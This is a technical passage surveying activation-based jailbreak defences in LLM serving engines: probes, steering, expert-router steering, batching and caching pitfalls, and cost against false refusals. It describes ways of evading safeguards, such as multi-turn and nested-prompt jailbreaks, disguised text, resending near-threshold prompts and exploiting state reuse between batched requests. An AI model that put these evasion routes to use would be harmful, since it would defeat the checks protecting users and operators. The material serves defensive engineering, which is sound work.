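A defence can also change the output of a single attention head. If a layer has two heads with outputs z₁ and z₂, its attention update is

W₁z₁ + W₂z₂

where W₁ and W₂ are parts of one weight matrix, called the output projection. The engine multiplies all the heads' outputs by this matrix in a single operation, after which there is no way to tell how much each head contributed. The hook therefore has to come just before the projection. ORIGAMI provides one there, and another where the engine computes the queries, keys and values.

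How far a change spreads depends on where it is made. A change to z₁ affects only the current token's update in that layer. A change to a key or value is stored in the KV cache and affects every later token that attends to it. It may also affect several heads, since many models share keys and values between heads. Blum and colleagues use this second location in their example method, which steers a model towards truthful answers.

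Not every change to a head needs a special hook. Adding a fixed vector αv to the first head's output gives

W₁(z₁ + αv) + W₂z₂ = (W₁z₁ + W₂z₂) + αW₁v

which is the same as adding the fixed vector αW₁v to the hidden state after attention. An ordinary steering hook can do this, and if every request gets the same push, a bias can too. A defence does need the hook before the projection if it has to read one head or weaken it for some requests only, because the amount to remove, W₁z₁, is different for every token.

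When a model is split across several GPUs, each GPU typically holds only some of the attention heads. vLLM Hook has to work out which heads each GPU holds before it can capture the right queries and keys.

### Steering the choice of experts

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, which replaces the MLP in each layer with a set of smaller networks called experts. For every token, a router gives each expert a score, called a logit. The k experts with the highest logits process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher logits. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router.

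Different experts may contribute to refusing or complying, so a defence can try to change which ones the model uses. Suppose the router gives four experts logits of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2, and the model uses the two with the highest logits (k = 2), which are the first and second. If a defence adds 0.8 to the third logit, raising it to 1.8, the model uses the first and third instead. The hook has to act after the router computes the logits and before the model selects experts, because by the end of the layer the wrong experts have already run.

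SteerMoE, a 2026 method by Fayyaz and colleagues, activates or deactivates experts in this way. Blum and colleagues implemented it in ORIGAMI with a hook on the router's logits in every layer and ran it inside the recorded graph on Mixtral-8x7B. They report that EasySteer's in-graph mode can't steer the router.

There is better evidence on jailbreaks for a similar method. te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MASCing*, change the logits g in each layer to

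g′ = g + ασs

where σ is the typical spread of the logits in that layer, α sets the overall strength, and s is a fixed list with one number per expert. To find s, they first trained a small network to predict from a prompt's logits whether the model would behave as intended. They then searched for the changes to the logits that most improved this prediction, with a penalty that kept most of the numbers near zero, and set the smallest ones to exactly zero. Training the small network took less than five minutes on one GPU.

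In tests on seven models, the method raised the average share of multi-turn jailbreaks that the models resisted from 52.5% to 83.9%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 4.3%. When attackers knew about the defence and adapted their prompts, but didn't know the values of s, the share rose from 30.7% to 74.3%. The method can also weaken refusals. With a different s, the models' compliance with requests for adult content rose from 52.6% to 82.0%.

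te Lintelo and colleagues use ordinary PyTorch hooks, but the calculation itself would be easy to record in a graph, since it only adds a fixed list of numbers. MASCing changes the logits only for the prompt, so an operator would need a mask with one entry per token and couldn't simply store ασs in the router as a bias.

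## Keeping each intervention attached to the right request

A serving engine combines many users' requests in one batch, so the software around the detector has to track which request's hidden state produced each score. If it matches scores to the wrong requests, it may refuse a harmless question and release the answer to a jailbreak, even if the detector scored every token correctly.

### A batch that changes at every step

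Engines such as vLLM use continuous batching, which means they assemble a new batch for every pass through the model. When one request finishes, a waiting request can take its place at the next pass. Blum and colleagues explain that a pass can mix prompt tokens from some requests with newly generated tokens from others. The engine arranges all these tokens in a single matrix, with one row per token.

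Suppose requests A and B are each generating an answer when C arrives with a prompt of seven tokens. A has row 0, B has row 1, and C has rows 2 to 8. If A then finishes, the next pass might have B in row 0 and C in row 1. The matrix doesn't show which request each row belongs to, so a hook has to get this from the engine's records. *vLLM-Lens* (Cooney and Black, 2026), for example, reads the position where each request's tokens begin and the list of request identifiers, then applies each operation only to the matching rows.

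That is enough for a defence that treats each pass separately. A monitor that builds up evidence over a whole answer must also store that evidence between passes, and may store it in the wrong place.

Take a monitor that averages a probe's margin over all the tokens of an answer and refuses if the average exceeds 2. It stores a running total and a token count for each row. Request A is a harmless question with a 300-token answer, and every token has a margin of −1. When A finishes, its row holds a total of −300 and a count of 300. Request B, a jailbreak, takes over the row, and each token of its answer has a margin of 4. The monitor should refuse B at the first token, but B has inherited A's score, so the average after that token is

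(−300 + 4)/(300 + 1) ≈ −0.98.

After 400 harmful tokens the average is still only 1,300/700, or about 1.86. If the answer ends there, the service releases all of it.

The error can also harm an innocent user. Suppose the monitor stopped a jailbreak at a total of 105 over 50 tokens, and a request for a recipe then takes over the row. The recipe's first token brings the total to 104 and the average to 104/51, or about 2.04, which is still high enough that the user gets a refusal because of the earlier jailbreak.

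An attacker might be able to cause the first error deliberately by sending long harmless requests to fill the rows with low scores, then sending the jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in LMSM's design by assuming that the attacker can send many requests at once and vary their lengths to influence how the engine reuses its capacity.

### Three requirements for a defence

LMSM takes its name and design from Linux Security Modules, a part of Linux that checks a security policy before a program can use a file or another protected object. Zhang and colleagues set three requirements for applying similar checks to a model's answers.

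Evidence must stay with the request that produced it. LMSM gives each request its own slot in GPU memory, tied to the engine's identifier for that request. The slot is empty when the engine admits the request, so B in the example would start with a total and count of zero. If the request moves from row 5 to row 2, LMSM still uses the same slot, and it frees the slot when the request finishes.

The system must run the checks that the policy declares and record that they ran. LMSM stores a step number with the captured activations, which makes a skipped capture detectable. If the engine is at step 812 and the stored number is 811, the activations are left over from the previous pass. For each request, LMSM also records which observations arrived and which checks ran. This record doesn't depend on the values observed, so it works for any probe or sparse feature.

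No output may leave before the checks that cover it have finished. LMSM holds the response at a release gate, which uses the record to sort each request into one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | An observation was missing or a check that was due didn't run | A fixed refusal |
| Not reached | The answer ended before the check was due | The answer or a refusal, as the operator chose in advance |
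| Completed | Every observation arrived and every check ran | The answer, a refusal or nothing further, as the rules decided |

A system that recorded only whether a rule had fired would release the answer in all three cases if no rule fired.

### Testing for mix-ups

To look for mix-ups, Zhang and colleagues submitted each of 852 prompts twice in each of 22 runs, for 37,488 requests in total. They capped answers at 512 tokens so that requests kept entering and leaving the batch. Fourteen runs used probes, and the other eight used the transcoder and the SAE. In each probe run, the engine reused the rows of finished requests more than 1,500 times. The team found no case in which evidence, stored state or a decision reached another request.

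LMSM's developers also tested short answers, which can end before the 64th token, where one of the policies makes its only check. In 5,704 requests for a sentence or two, LMSM recorded "not reached" exactly when the answer ended before that check. In the earlier tests, LMSM refused every request whose observations the developers had removed. Together, these results are good evidence that the mechanism works, though they all come from the developers themselves.

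To test the effect of removing these protections, the team stored the state by row instead of by request and stopped clearing it for new requests. They left the probes and thresholds unchanged. With the policy that checks at every step, 904 of 1,704 decisions changed, and the service released 878 responses to HarmBench prompts that it had previously refused. The policy that checks once did better because it requires specific observations from the prompt and from two stretches of the answer, and LMSM refused requests whose records lacked some of them.

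In many of the 878 responses, the model itself probably refused or said nothing dangerous. The 852 prompts appear to be the paper's 602 HarmBench prompts and 250 XSTest prompts, which would make 1,204 HarmBench requests in the run. Without any defence, about 39% of this model's answers to HarmBench are harmful, or roughly 470 out of 1,204. The test still shows that ordinary batching can make a working detector nearly useless without any special effort by an attacker.

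### Why identical prompts can get different decisions

In vLLM's normal mode, the two copies of a prompt received different decisions in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs under the probe policies. Rounding caused these differences, though they look like a mix-up between requests.

A GPU rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. GPU kernels may group their additions differently depending on the size of the batch, so a request's hidden states can depend slightly on which other requests are in the same batch. If a score is very close to the threshold, the difference can change the decision. It can also change which token the model picks, after which the answers to the same request in different batches, and their scores, may drift further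 apart.

vLLM has a batch-invariant mode, which makes the result for each request independent of the rest of the batch. In this mode, both copies received the same decision in all 5,964 pairs. That also strengthens the evidence against mix-ups, since rounding could no longer explain a difference. The mode reduces throughput, though Zhang and colleagues don't say by how much, and it isn't available for Gemma-3-4B.

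In the normal mode, a user whose jailbreak scores just above the threshold could resend it when the server is busier and might get an answer. Batch-invariant arithmetic prevents this by keeping the score from changing with batch size. Resending may still work if the service picks tokens at random, because the model may write a different answer each time.

### Reusing stored prompts

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot. With prefix caching, the engine stores the keys and values for this text once and reuses them for later requests. The model doesn't process the stored tokens again, so any defence that reads activations has fewer to read. FGAS, for example, averages an MLP's output over every token of the prompt. With a stored prefix, it would average only the new tokens, and its threshold might no longer be right.

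LMSM avoids this by reading the prompt only at its last token, which vLLM always computes and which can still attend to the whole prompt.

Steering is harder to confine to one request, because a defence that steers the prompt at layer 15 changes the keys and values that later layers store. A later request with the same opening may reuse them even if it shouldn't be steered. A request that needs steering may also reuse keys and values computed without it, which is worse for safety.

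vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, part of the engine's documentation, explains how vLLM decides what to reuse. The engine divides text into blocks of, say, 16 tokens and gives each full block a hash, a short code computed from

- the hash of the block before it
- the tokens in the block
- anything else that makes the block unique, such as the LoRA adapter in use or the content of an image.

LoRA adapters are on the list because they can change the keys and values for the same text. Steering does this too, but the documentation doesn't list it. Two requests with the same tokens and different steering would therefore get the same hash, unless the steering software adds something to tell them apart.

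A one-time change to stored keys and values can affect a whole answer. The 2025 paper *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* describes a method that changes the cache only once, which was enough to make small models reason in more explicit steps. The researchers designed their changes to have that effect, so a change left in the cache by accident would probably do less, but it wouldn't necessarily fade after a few tokens.

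An operator can keep steered and unsteered prefixes separate with a cache salt, an extra value that vLLM adds to the first block's hash. Each later hash depends on the one before it, so one salt separates the whole prefix. The service would need a different salt for each combination of steering vector and strength, and would have to set it itself, since an attacker could otherwise choose the unsteered version. The engine would also have to process and store the shared text once for each setting.

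A salt works if the software chooses the strength before the model reads the prompt, as TRYLOCK's separate classifier does. CAST decides only after reading the prompt. If two prompts share their first 500 tokens and differ in the last ten, CAST might steer one and not the other. The stored values for the 500 tokens would then depend on the text after them. ORIGAMI's version of CAST should avoid this, because it decides separately for each token, based only on the text so far. Its stored values would then remain correct as long as every request that shares them uses the same defences and settings.

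Blum and colleagues report that ORIGAMI can't yet run different defences for requests that share a cached prefix. An operator who turns a defence on or changes its strength should clear the cache, or new requests may reuse values computed before the change.

The report on version 1 of vLLM Hook, by Ko and colleagues, doesn't discuss prefix caching, so an operator should test whether two requests with the same prompt but different steering share cached values. Until that has been tested, turning prefix caching off is safer.

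Limiting steering to the answer protects the stored prompt, but vLLM also stores full blocks of generated text. If the user continues the conversation, the next request may reuse the keys and values of the steered answer.

### Prompts processed in chunks

A very long prompt would delay the other requests in the batch, so the engine can split it over several passes. This is called chunked prefill. If the limit is 2,048 tokens per pass, a 10,000-token prompt takes five passes.

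A defence written for a single pass may then treat the end of a chunk as the end of the prompt. SafeInt, which rewrites the hidden state of the prompt's last token, would change five tokens instead of one if its code took the last row on each pass. Chunking also affects a condition that tests the whole prompt. If the harmful request is in the last chunk, then by the time the test fires, the engine has already stored the keys and values for the first 8,192 tokens without steering. If the request is in the first chunk, the software has to keep the test's result through the next four passes.

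LMSM waits for the true last token of the prompt. Splitting the prompt also changes the rounding slightly, just as changing the batch does. When Zhang and colleagues turned on all of vLLM's default optimisations, including chunked prefill, the probe policies' attack success and false-refusal rates changed by at most 0.7 percentage points. Blum and colleagues ran all their ORIGAMI comparisons with chunked prefill on, but they were measuring speed. Ko and colleagues don't discuss chunked prefill.

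### When the CPU runs ahead

Between passes, an engine's CPU updates the state of each request, chooses the next batch and sends out finished text. Red Hat's *vLLM V1* (2025) notes that this work takes a growing share of the time as GPUs get faster. Asynchronous scheduling shortens the gap between passes by letting the CPU prepare the next one before the current one finishes.

The CPU's count of the tokens in an answer can then differ from the number the GPU has produced, so a policy that should check after token 64 might check at the wrong point. The engine may also start one pass too many. If an answer ends at token 40 and the GPU has already begun token 41, the hook captures activations for a token that isn't part of the answer. vLLM-Lens removes these extra activations before returning the rest.

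LMSM counts each request's passes separately instead of relying on the CPU's token count. When a rule fires, the GPU ends the answer itself. The gate holds the text regardless, so no text gets through even if the message to the CPU is late. This works only for rules that run on the GPU.

ORIGAMI's steering also stays on the GPU, so a CPU delay shouldn't affect its decisions. It sends its probe scores to the CPU between passes, when the engine already waits for the CPU to schedule the next batch. Asynchronous scheduling is meant to remove that wait, so the scores might arrive a step later. Ko and colleagues don't say whether vLLM Hook works with asynchronous scheduling.

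### Tokens that the engine guesses and discards

In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one pass. The engine keeps the guesses up to the first rejection and discards the rest. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, a 2026 paper on faster reasoning, gives the standard rule. The engine accepts a guess with probability

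min(1, p/d)

where p is the target model's probability for that token and d is the draft model's. After a rejection, the engine picks a replacement from the tokens that the target model favours more than the draft model does. The final text then has exactly the same probabilities as if the target model had written it alone.

A monitor has to discard the probe scores for any draft tokens that the target model rejects. Suppose the draft model guesses five tokens and the target model rejects the third. The target model has computed hidden states for all five, but the last three never become part of the answer. If the third scores high on a probe, a monitor that ignores the rejection may block a harmless response. Each pass can also add several tokens at once, so a check due at token 64 may fall in the middle of a pass.

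Steering the target model still works, but it can make the guesses less useful. *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, a 2026 paper on acceptance rates, gives the chance of accepting a token as

1 − TV(p, d)

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. Suppose that for the first word of an answer to a jailbreak, the models choose between only two words:

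| | "Sure" | "Sorry" | Chance of accepting the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft model | 80% | 20% | |
| Target model, unsteered | 70% | 30% | 90% |
| Target model, steered | 10% | 90% | 30% |

If these rates applied to every guess and the draft model guessed four tokens at a time, the engine would produce about 4.1 tokens per pass without steering and 1.4 with it. The slowdown should be temporary in practice, because once the answer begins with "Sorry", the draft model is likely to continue the refusal too.

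Some engines use a simpler method that picks the replacement from the target model's full probability distribution, without correcting for the draft model's probabilities. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* describes this approximation as widely used. In the example, it would raise the chance of "Sure" from 10% to 17%, because a rejected "Sure" has another 10% chance of being picked as the replacement. An unsteered draft model would then weaken the defence as well as slow generation.

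LMSM does not start with speculative decoding turned on. Blum and colleagues tested ORIGAMI only in vLLM's default configuration, which has no draft model, and the report on vLLM Hook doesn't discuss speculative decoding. An operator who needs it would have to add the missing support and repeat the tests for interventions applied to the wrong request.

### Models on several GPUs

Large models often don't fit on one GPU, so tensor parallelism has each GPU compute part of every layer. The GPUs then add their results together so that each has the complete hidden state. If two GPUs each add the steering vector αr to their partial results before this sum, the hidden state moves by 2αr instead of αr. If only one GPU adds it after the sum, the two copies of the hidden state no longer match. vLLM-Lens therefore steers on every GPU, but it captures the residual stream on only one because all the copies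 are the same.

In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a different group of layers. CAST's test at layer 12 and its write at layer 15 might then run on different GPUs, in which case the engine would have to send the test result along with the hidden states. vLLM-Lens supports pipeline parallelism, but its vectors come with the request, so it has no test result to send between GPUs.

Blum and colleagues ran ORIGAMI with tensor parallelism on two to eight GPUs. vLLM Hook's attention capture also works with tensor parallelism. LMSM doesn't support splitting a model across GPUs, or data parallelism, in which several copies of the model share the traffic.

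The table summarises what each team reports for its latest version:

| Optimisation | LMSM | ORIGAMI | vLLM Hook, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix caching | Yes | Only with the same defences for every request that shares a prefix | Not stated |
| Chunked prefill | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Asynchronous scheduling | Yes, for rules that run on the GPU | Not stated | Not stated |
| Speculative decoding | No | Not tested | Not stated |
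| Several GPUs | No | Yes, with tensor parallelism | Tensor parallelism, at least for attention capture |

An operator can't fill LMSM's gaps by adding vLLM Hook to the same engine, because LMSM uses the first version of vLLM's model runner (the component that prepares each batch and runs the model) and vLLM Hook now requires the second.

### When steering changes the evidence

Two defences can interfere within one request even when every request is kept separate, because all defences read and change the same residual stream. ORIGAMI gives each defence its own memory for flags and results, but a steering vector still changes what a probe in a later layer reads.

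Adding αv to a hidden state changes a probe's margin by α(w·v), just as it changes a refusal score. The probe in the earlier worked example, with w = (1, −1) and a threshold of 0.25, flagged the disguised jailbreak with a margin of 0.5. If the operator also steers for an unrelated purpose by adding (−0.3, 0.4), the margin falls by 0.7 to −0.2, and the probe misses the jailbreak. This vector is at right angles to the refusal direction (0.8, 0.6), so it doesn't change the refusal score, and an operator who checked only whether the vector weakened refusals would not notice the problem.

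Steering towards refusal can cause the opposite error, where the probe flags a harmless prompt. With α = 3, steering raises the average harmless prompt's margin from 0 to 0.6, which is enough for the probe to flag it.

Attention-based rules have a similar weakness. The 2026 paper *Don't Lose Focus* found that steering a model's queries redirects its attention as a side effect. Attention Tracker detects an attack by a drop in attention to the user's instruction, so this steering could hide an attack or cause a false alarm.

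The remedy Zhang and colleagues suggest is to read the activations before the steering takes effect, but this is not always possible. When a probe and a steering vector act at the same point in a layer, ORIGAMI runs them in the order the operator lists them, so the operator can put the probe first. That doesn't help if the steering starts in an earlier layer. With steering at layers 15 to 23 and a probe at layer 24, for example, the probe can only read steered activations. The operator would have to move the probe to layer 15 or earlier, run the model a second time without steering, or fit the probe to steered activations. With conditional steering, the last option may need separate thresholds for steered and unsteered requests.

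Combining the two would also remove a useful guarantee from LMSM. Its rules can only refuse a request or end a response, so adding a rule can never make the policy more permissive. A steering rule could make it more permissive by hiding evidence that another rule needs. Testing would also be harder because steering changes both the activations and the text. The operator could no longer use a single run without intervention to predict what every combination of rules would block, and would need a new run for each combination. Four steering defences that can each be on or off have 16 combinations, and more if their strengths also vary.

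## Weighing protection against false refusals, delay and cost

An operator deciding whether to deploy one of these defences has to work out from benchmark percentages how many users it would affect and how many GPUs it would need. Because harmful requests are probably rare, even a defence with a low false-refusal rate can refuse many more harmless requests than harmful ones.

### A million requests

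Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and runs LMSM's one-check policy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, that policy cut attack success on HarmBench from 39.4% to 3.3% and intervened on 2.2% of ordinary requests. At those rates, it would prevent 361 harmful responses, reducing the number from 394 to 33. It would also intervene on about 22,000 of the 999,000 ordinary requests.

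The service therefore disrupts about 61 ordinary requests for each harmful response it prevents. In general, this ratio is

(1 − π)f / (π(a − a′))

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, f is the share of ordinary requests that the defence affects, and a and a′ are the attack success rates without and with it. The ratio depends heavily on π:

| Harmful requests | Harmful responses prevented | Ordinary requests affected | Affected per response prevented |
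|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,610 | 21,800 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 361 | 22,000 | 61 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36 | 22,000 | 609 |

Whether 61 is acceptable depends on the harm. It may be justified to stop instructions for a weapon, but hardly to stop song lyrics. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts the same weight as ten points of missed attacks. If 1,000 requests in a million are harmful, 9,990 false alarms count the same as 100 missed attacks, or about 100 to one. By that standard, 61 would be acceptable.

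### Why live traffic gives different numbers

The calculation assumes that real harmful requests succeed as often as HarmBench prompts sent once. Attackers can rephrase a refused request and try again, so more than 33 of the 1,000 might eventually succeed. The estimate also depends on which classifier judges the responses. On the HarmBench prompts not used in development, the success rate measured by the HarmBench classifier implies 84 harmful responses per 1,000 requests, while the rate measured by Llama Guard implies 22.

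The 2.2% figure depends on the mix of ordinary requests. LMSM lost no answers on the maths and programming tasks, so a writing assistant would probably lose more than 2.2% of its answers and a coding assistant less.

Even thresholds set on real conversations can give different refusal rates in use. Cunningham and colleagues set two of Anthropic's text-based systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the systems refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic. An operator can measure its own rate with a shadow deployment, as Anthropic did, but someone still has to read a sample of the flagged exchanges to estimate how many were harmless.

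### A cheap check before a costly one

An operator can reduce false refusals, as Anthropic does, by sending flagged exchanges to a slower, more accurate classifier. If this classifier clears 95% of the flagged ordinary requests and confirms 90% of the harmful ones, the number of ordinary requests affected falls from 22,000 to 1,100, and the number of harmful responses prevented falls from 361 to about 325. That reduces the number of ordinary requests affected per harmful response prevented from 61 to about 3.4. The classifier processes at most 23,000 of the million exchanges. It would clear fewer ordinary requests if the same unusual wording caused false positives in both checks.

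The second check examines only the exchanges that the probe flags, so the operator should set the probe's threshold low to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the second check, and the full system refuses 0.05%. Out of a million requests, the probe would escalate 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. The 500 isn't directly comparable with LMSM's 22,000, because Anthropic's system covers only weapons of mass destruction, while LMSM's probes cover 15 kinds of harm.

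The saving in compute comes mostly from making the first check cheap. Let the second classifier cost 1 unit per exchange. Anthropic's earlier cascade began with a text classifier that cost about a third as much and passed on about 10% of traffic, for an average of

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

units per exchange, more than three-quarters of it for the first check. A probe costs almost nothing, so with 5.5% of traffic passed on, the average is about 0.055. That is an eighth as much, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

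Google DeepMind's combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash worked best when it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini. Sending more than that raised the error rate, because the probe was more accurate than Gemini on the prompts it classified with high confidence.

### How many GPUs a defence needs

A service that needs 100 GPUs without a defence needs 100/k GPUs with it, where k is the fraction of throughput that remains. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' measurements.

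| Defence | Measured effect | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|
| LMSM inside the recorded graph | Keeps at least 96.4% of throughput | About 104 |
| The same, on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters | Keeps 98.6% to 99.4% | About 101 |
| Llama Guard 3 on finished responses | Adds 9.6% to the time | About 110 |
| Python hook in eager mode | Keeps 35% to 49% | 204 to 286 |

These figures assume that:

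- the GPUs are fully busy, and capacity grows in proportion to their number
- each GPU runs its own copy of the model
- the slowdown is the same as in the tests, which used a single H100 and, for the first and last rows, Qwen3-4B with answers of 256 tokens
- added time for Llama Guard translates directly into added GPUs.

A service with idle GPUs might not need to buy any more, but its users would still receive text more slowly. The table also leaves out the time a defence saves by ending harmful responses early.

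By this estimate, an operator whose engine can run only Python hooks would do better with a text classifier. Even a very large classifier might cost less than the hooks. Kramár and colleagues say that monitoring every interaction with a model as capable as the protected one could double the cost, which would mean about 200 GPUs.

An operator who still wants hooks could use them for only part of the traffic. If a text check sent 5% of requests to servers in eager mode and the rest to normal servers, the service would need about 105 to 109 GPUs, plus whatever the text check used.

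### Streaming the answer or holding it

At 50 tokens per second, a model takes 20 seconds to write a 1,000-token answer. Users see the first words almost at once if the service streams the answer, but they wait the full 20 seconds if it holds the answer until it is complete. The delay matters less when the answer goes to another program that needs the whole answer anyway.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a service needs to hold each token only until the checks that cover it have finished. With one check at token 64, it could hold the answer for about 1.3 seconds and then stream it, but the text after that token would be unchecked.

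A service that checks every step could show users the text after a short delay. LMSM's policy of this kind intervened after a median of 14 tokens. If the service always held back the latest 14 tokens, or about 0.3 seconds of text, users would see nothing from about half of the responses that the policy catches, and some text from the other half. The delay might need to be longer for a model that answers directly, since Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first in these tests.

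An attacker may gain little from a few sentences of a long set of instructions, but a single line can be enough if the secret is a short formula. The operator therefore needs to know how much of an answer it takes to do harm.

### One late check or continuous checks

Short answers are the main problem for a policy that checks only at token 64. If the operator releases them unchecked, an attacker can avoid the check by asking for one step at a time and limiting each answer to 40 words. Refusing them would be impractical if, say, 30% of answers end before token 64, because the service would lose 300,000 answers in every million.

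Zhang and colleagues suggest one check for services with long answers and continuous checks for those with short ones. In the million-request example, the continuous policy would prevent about 340 harmful responses, slightly fewer than the one-check policy. It also refused more of the harmless questions in XSTest, and the team doesn't report how often it refused ordinary requests. An operator could instead keep the check at token 64 and add a separate rule for answers that end before then. That rule would need its own threshold because it would use fewer tokens.

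Checking the prompt alone avoids the problem of short answers but misses some attacks. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a harmful question across several code functions and told the model to reassemble it. Such attacks often became detectable only once the model began doing so in its answer.

### Model changes and access to weights

An activation defence depends on the internal representations of one version of a model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines what happens when a developer updates the model but not the monitor. It covers 2,520 test cases, and the updates include fine-tuning and quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits.

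Some of the damage can be repaired without new labels, by using activations from the old and new models on the same prompts to realign them. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. But a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70, and a probe that meets this standard may still be too inaccurate for a public service.

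A probe can also keep its AUROC while its false-refusal rate changes, if its scores shift relative to the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* finds that fine-tuning for safety shifts this rate more than the same amount of general fine-tuning. When the base version of Qwen2.5-7B was replaced with the chat version, the rate at a fixed threshold stayed within a factor of two. In the million-request example, a doubling would raise the number of ordinary requests affected from 22,000 to 44,000.

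Refitting a probe takes fairly little training. Anthropic's probe needed only about a quarter of the available training exchanges. Choosing a good probe takes more work, because results vary with the random starting values. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times and kept the version that did best on validation data.

A text classifier doesn't read activations, so the operator can keep it when the model changes. Anthropic compared text classifiers that guarded different Claude models because it judged that a system's robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The operator should still retest the classifier with each new model, which may write harmful answers in a different style.

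| | Activation defence | Text classifier | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the protected model? | No | Yes | No |
| Work after a model update | Recalibrate or refit, then retest | Retest | Retest, and usually train again |
| Access to weights | Needed | Not needed | Usually needed |
| Added computation per request | Small if graph-safe | Depends on the classifier's size | Almost none |

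Companies that rent a closed model can add only text classifiers and safety instructions, and rely on the provider for the rest.

Safety training requires no changes to the serving engine, but its results vary greatly. Apart from ThinkSafe, the five training methods in Zhang and colleagues' comparison left attack success on HarmBench between 32% and 44%, versus 38% for the untrained model. One of them also raised false refusals on XSTest from 0.8% to 32%. An operator who retrains a model can still add LMSM, but has to fit the probes to the new weights.

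### Which combinations help

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tests combinations of defences that don't need access to weights. It covers 19 attacks and 15 defences of three kinds: guards that check the prompt, changes to the prompt, and guards that check the output. The attacker can send only single prompts and see only the text of the replies.

Each attack gets between 5 and 80 queries per harmful goal, depending on its type, and succeeds if any query works. This is a harder test for a defence than one attempt per prompt. The study chose five effective attacks and ran them on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 with 100 harmful goals. It then combined the defences that had done well individually or with others of the same kind, and recommended three combinations:

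| Combination | Relative cut in attack success | Change in AlpacaEval wins | Parameters in added models | Added delay | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards, a safety reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 s | 7.6% to 8.0% |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s | 7.2% to 8.0% |
| Two smaller input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | None | 1.2% |

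The false-refusal rates were measured on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, neither of which refused any of the safe questions without a defence. On these newer models, the combinations cut attack success by 85% to 100%. The smallest combination refuses the fewest safe questions but loses the most AlpacaEval wins.

Combining guards at different stages helps because they miss different attacks. ReNeLLM uses a language model to rewrite a request and nest it in another task. It succeeded on about half of the goals against the two input guards in the first combination, but on at most 4% against the three output guards. SequentialBreak places the request in a chain of other prompts. It succeeded on about 20% of the goals against the input guards and just over half against the output guards. With both sets of guards, ReNeLLM succeeded on 1% and SequentialBreak on 15% to 19%.

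Adding the safety reminder then cut SequentialBreak's success to 5% or 6%, although the reminder alone did almost nothing against that attack. ReNeLLM's success, however, rose to between 5% and 7%. Adding a fourth output guard, the same kind as the first three, increased the average reduction in attack success only from 86.7% to 87.6%, while putting two input guards in front of the original three increased it to 95.9%.

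*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* didn't test any activation defences, so it can't show whether a probe would add as much as another guard. It also used attacks chosen for their success against undefended models, and none was designed to get past the guards.

### The case for text classifiers alone

An operator may reasonably use only text classifiers. They work with closed models, require no changes to the serving engine, and can stay in place when the model is replaced. The combinations above blocked most attacks in a test that allowed repeated attempts.

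Attackers can disguise text to get past a classifier, but the disguise often makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. This difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

A probe may also save little compute in absolute terms. Anthropic's original pair of text classifiers added 23% to compute. If that figure also applies to the oldest system in its later comparison, the cascade of two text classifiers adds about 6.4%, and the system with a probe adds about 0.8%. Compared with the cascade, the probe would save between five and six GPUs for a service with 100. It would save more than 5,000 for a company with 100,000, which would easily justify the engineering.

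Adding a probe to an existing text filter helps less than the first calculation suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding LMSM to Llama Guard cut harmful releases on HarmBench from 3.3% to 0.5%, which would prevent another 28 harmful responses per 1,000 harmful requests. But most of LMSM's false refusals on XSTest were on questions that Llama Guard had allowed. If the same is true of ordinary requests, LMSM would still affect close to 22,000 of them, or nearly 800 for each additional harmful response prevented.
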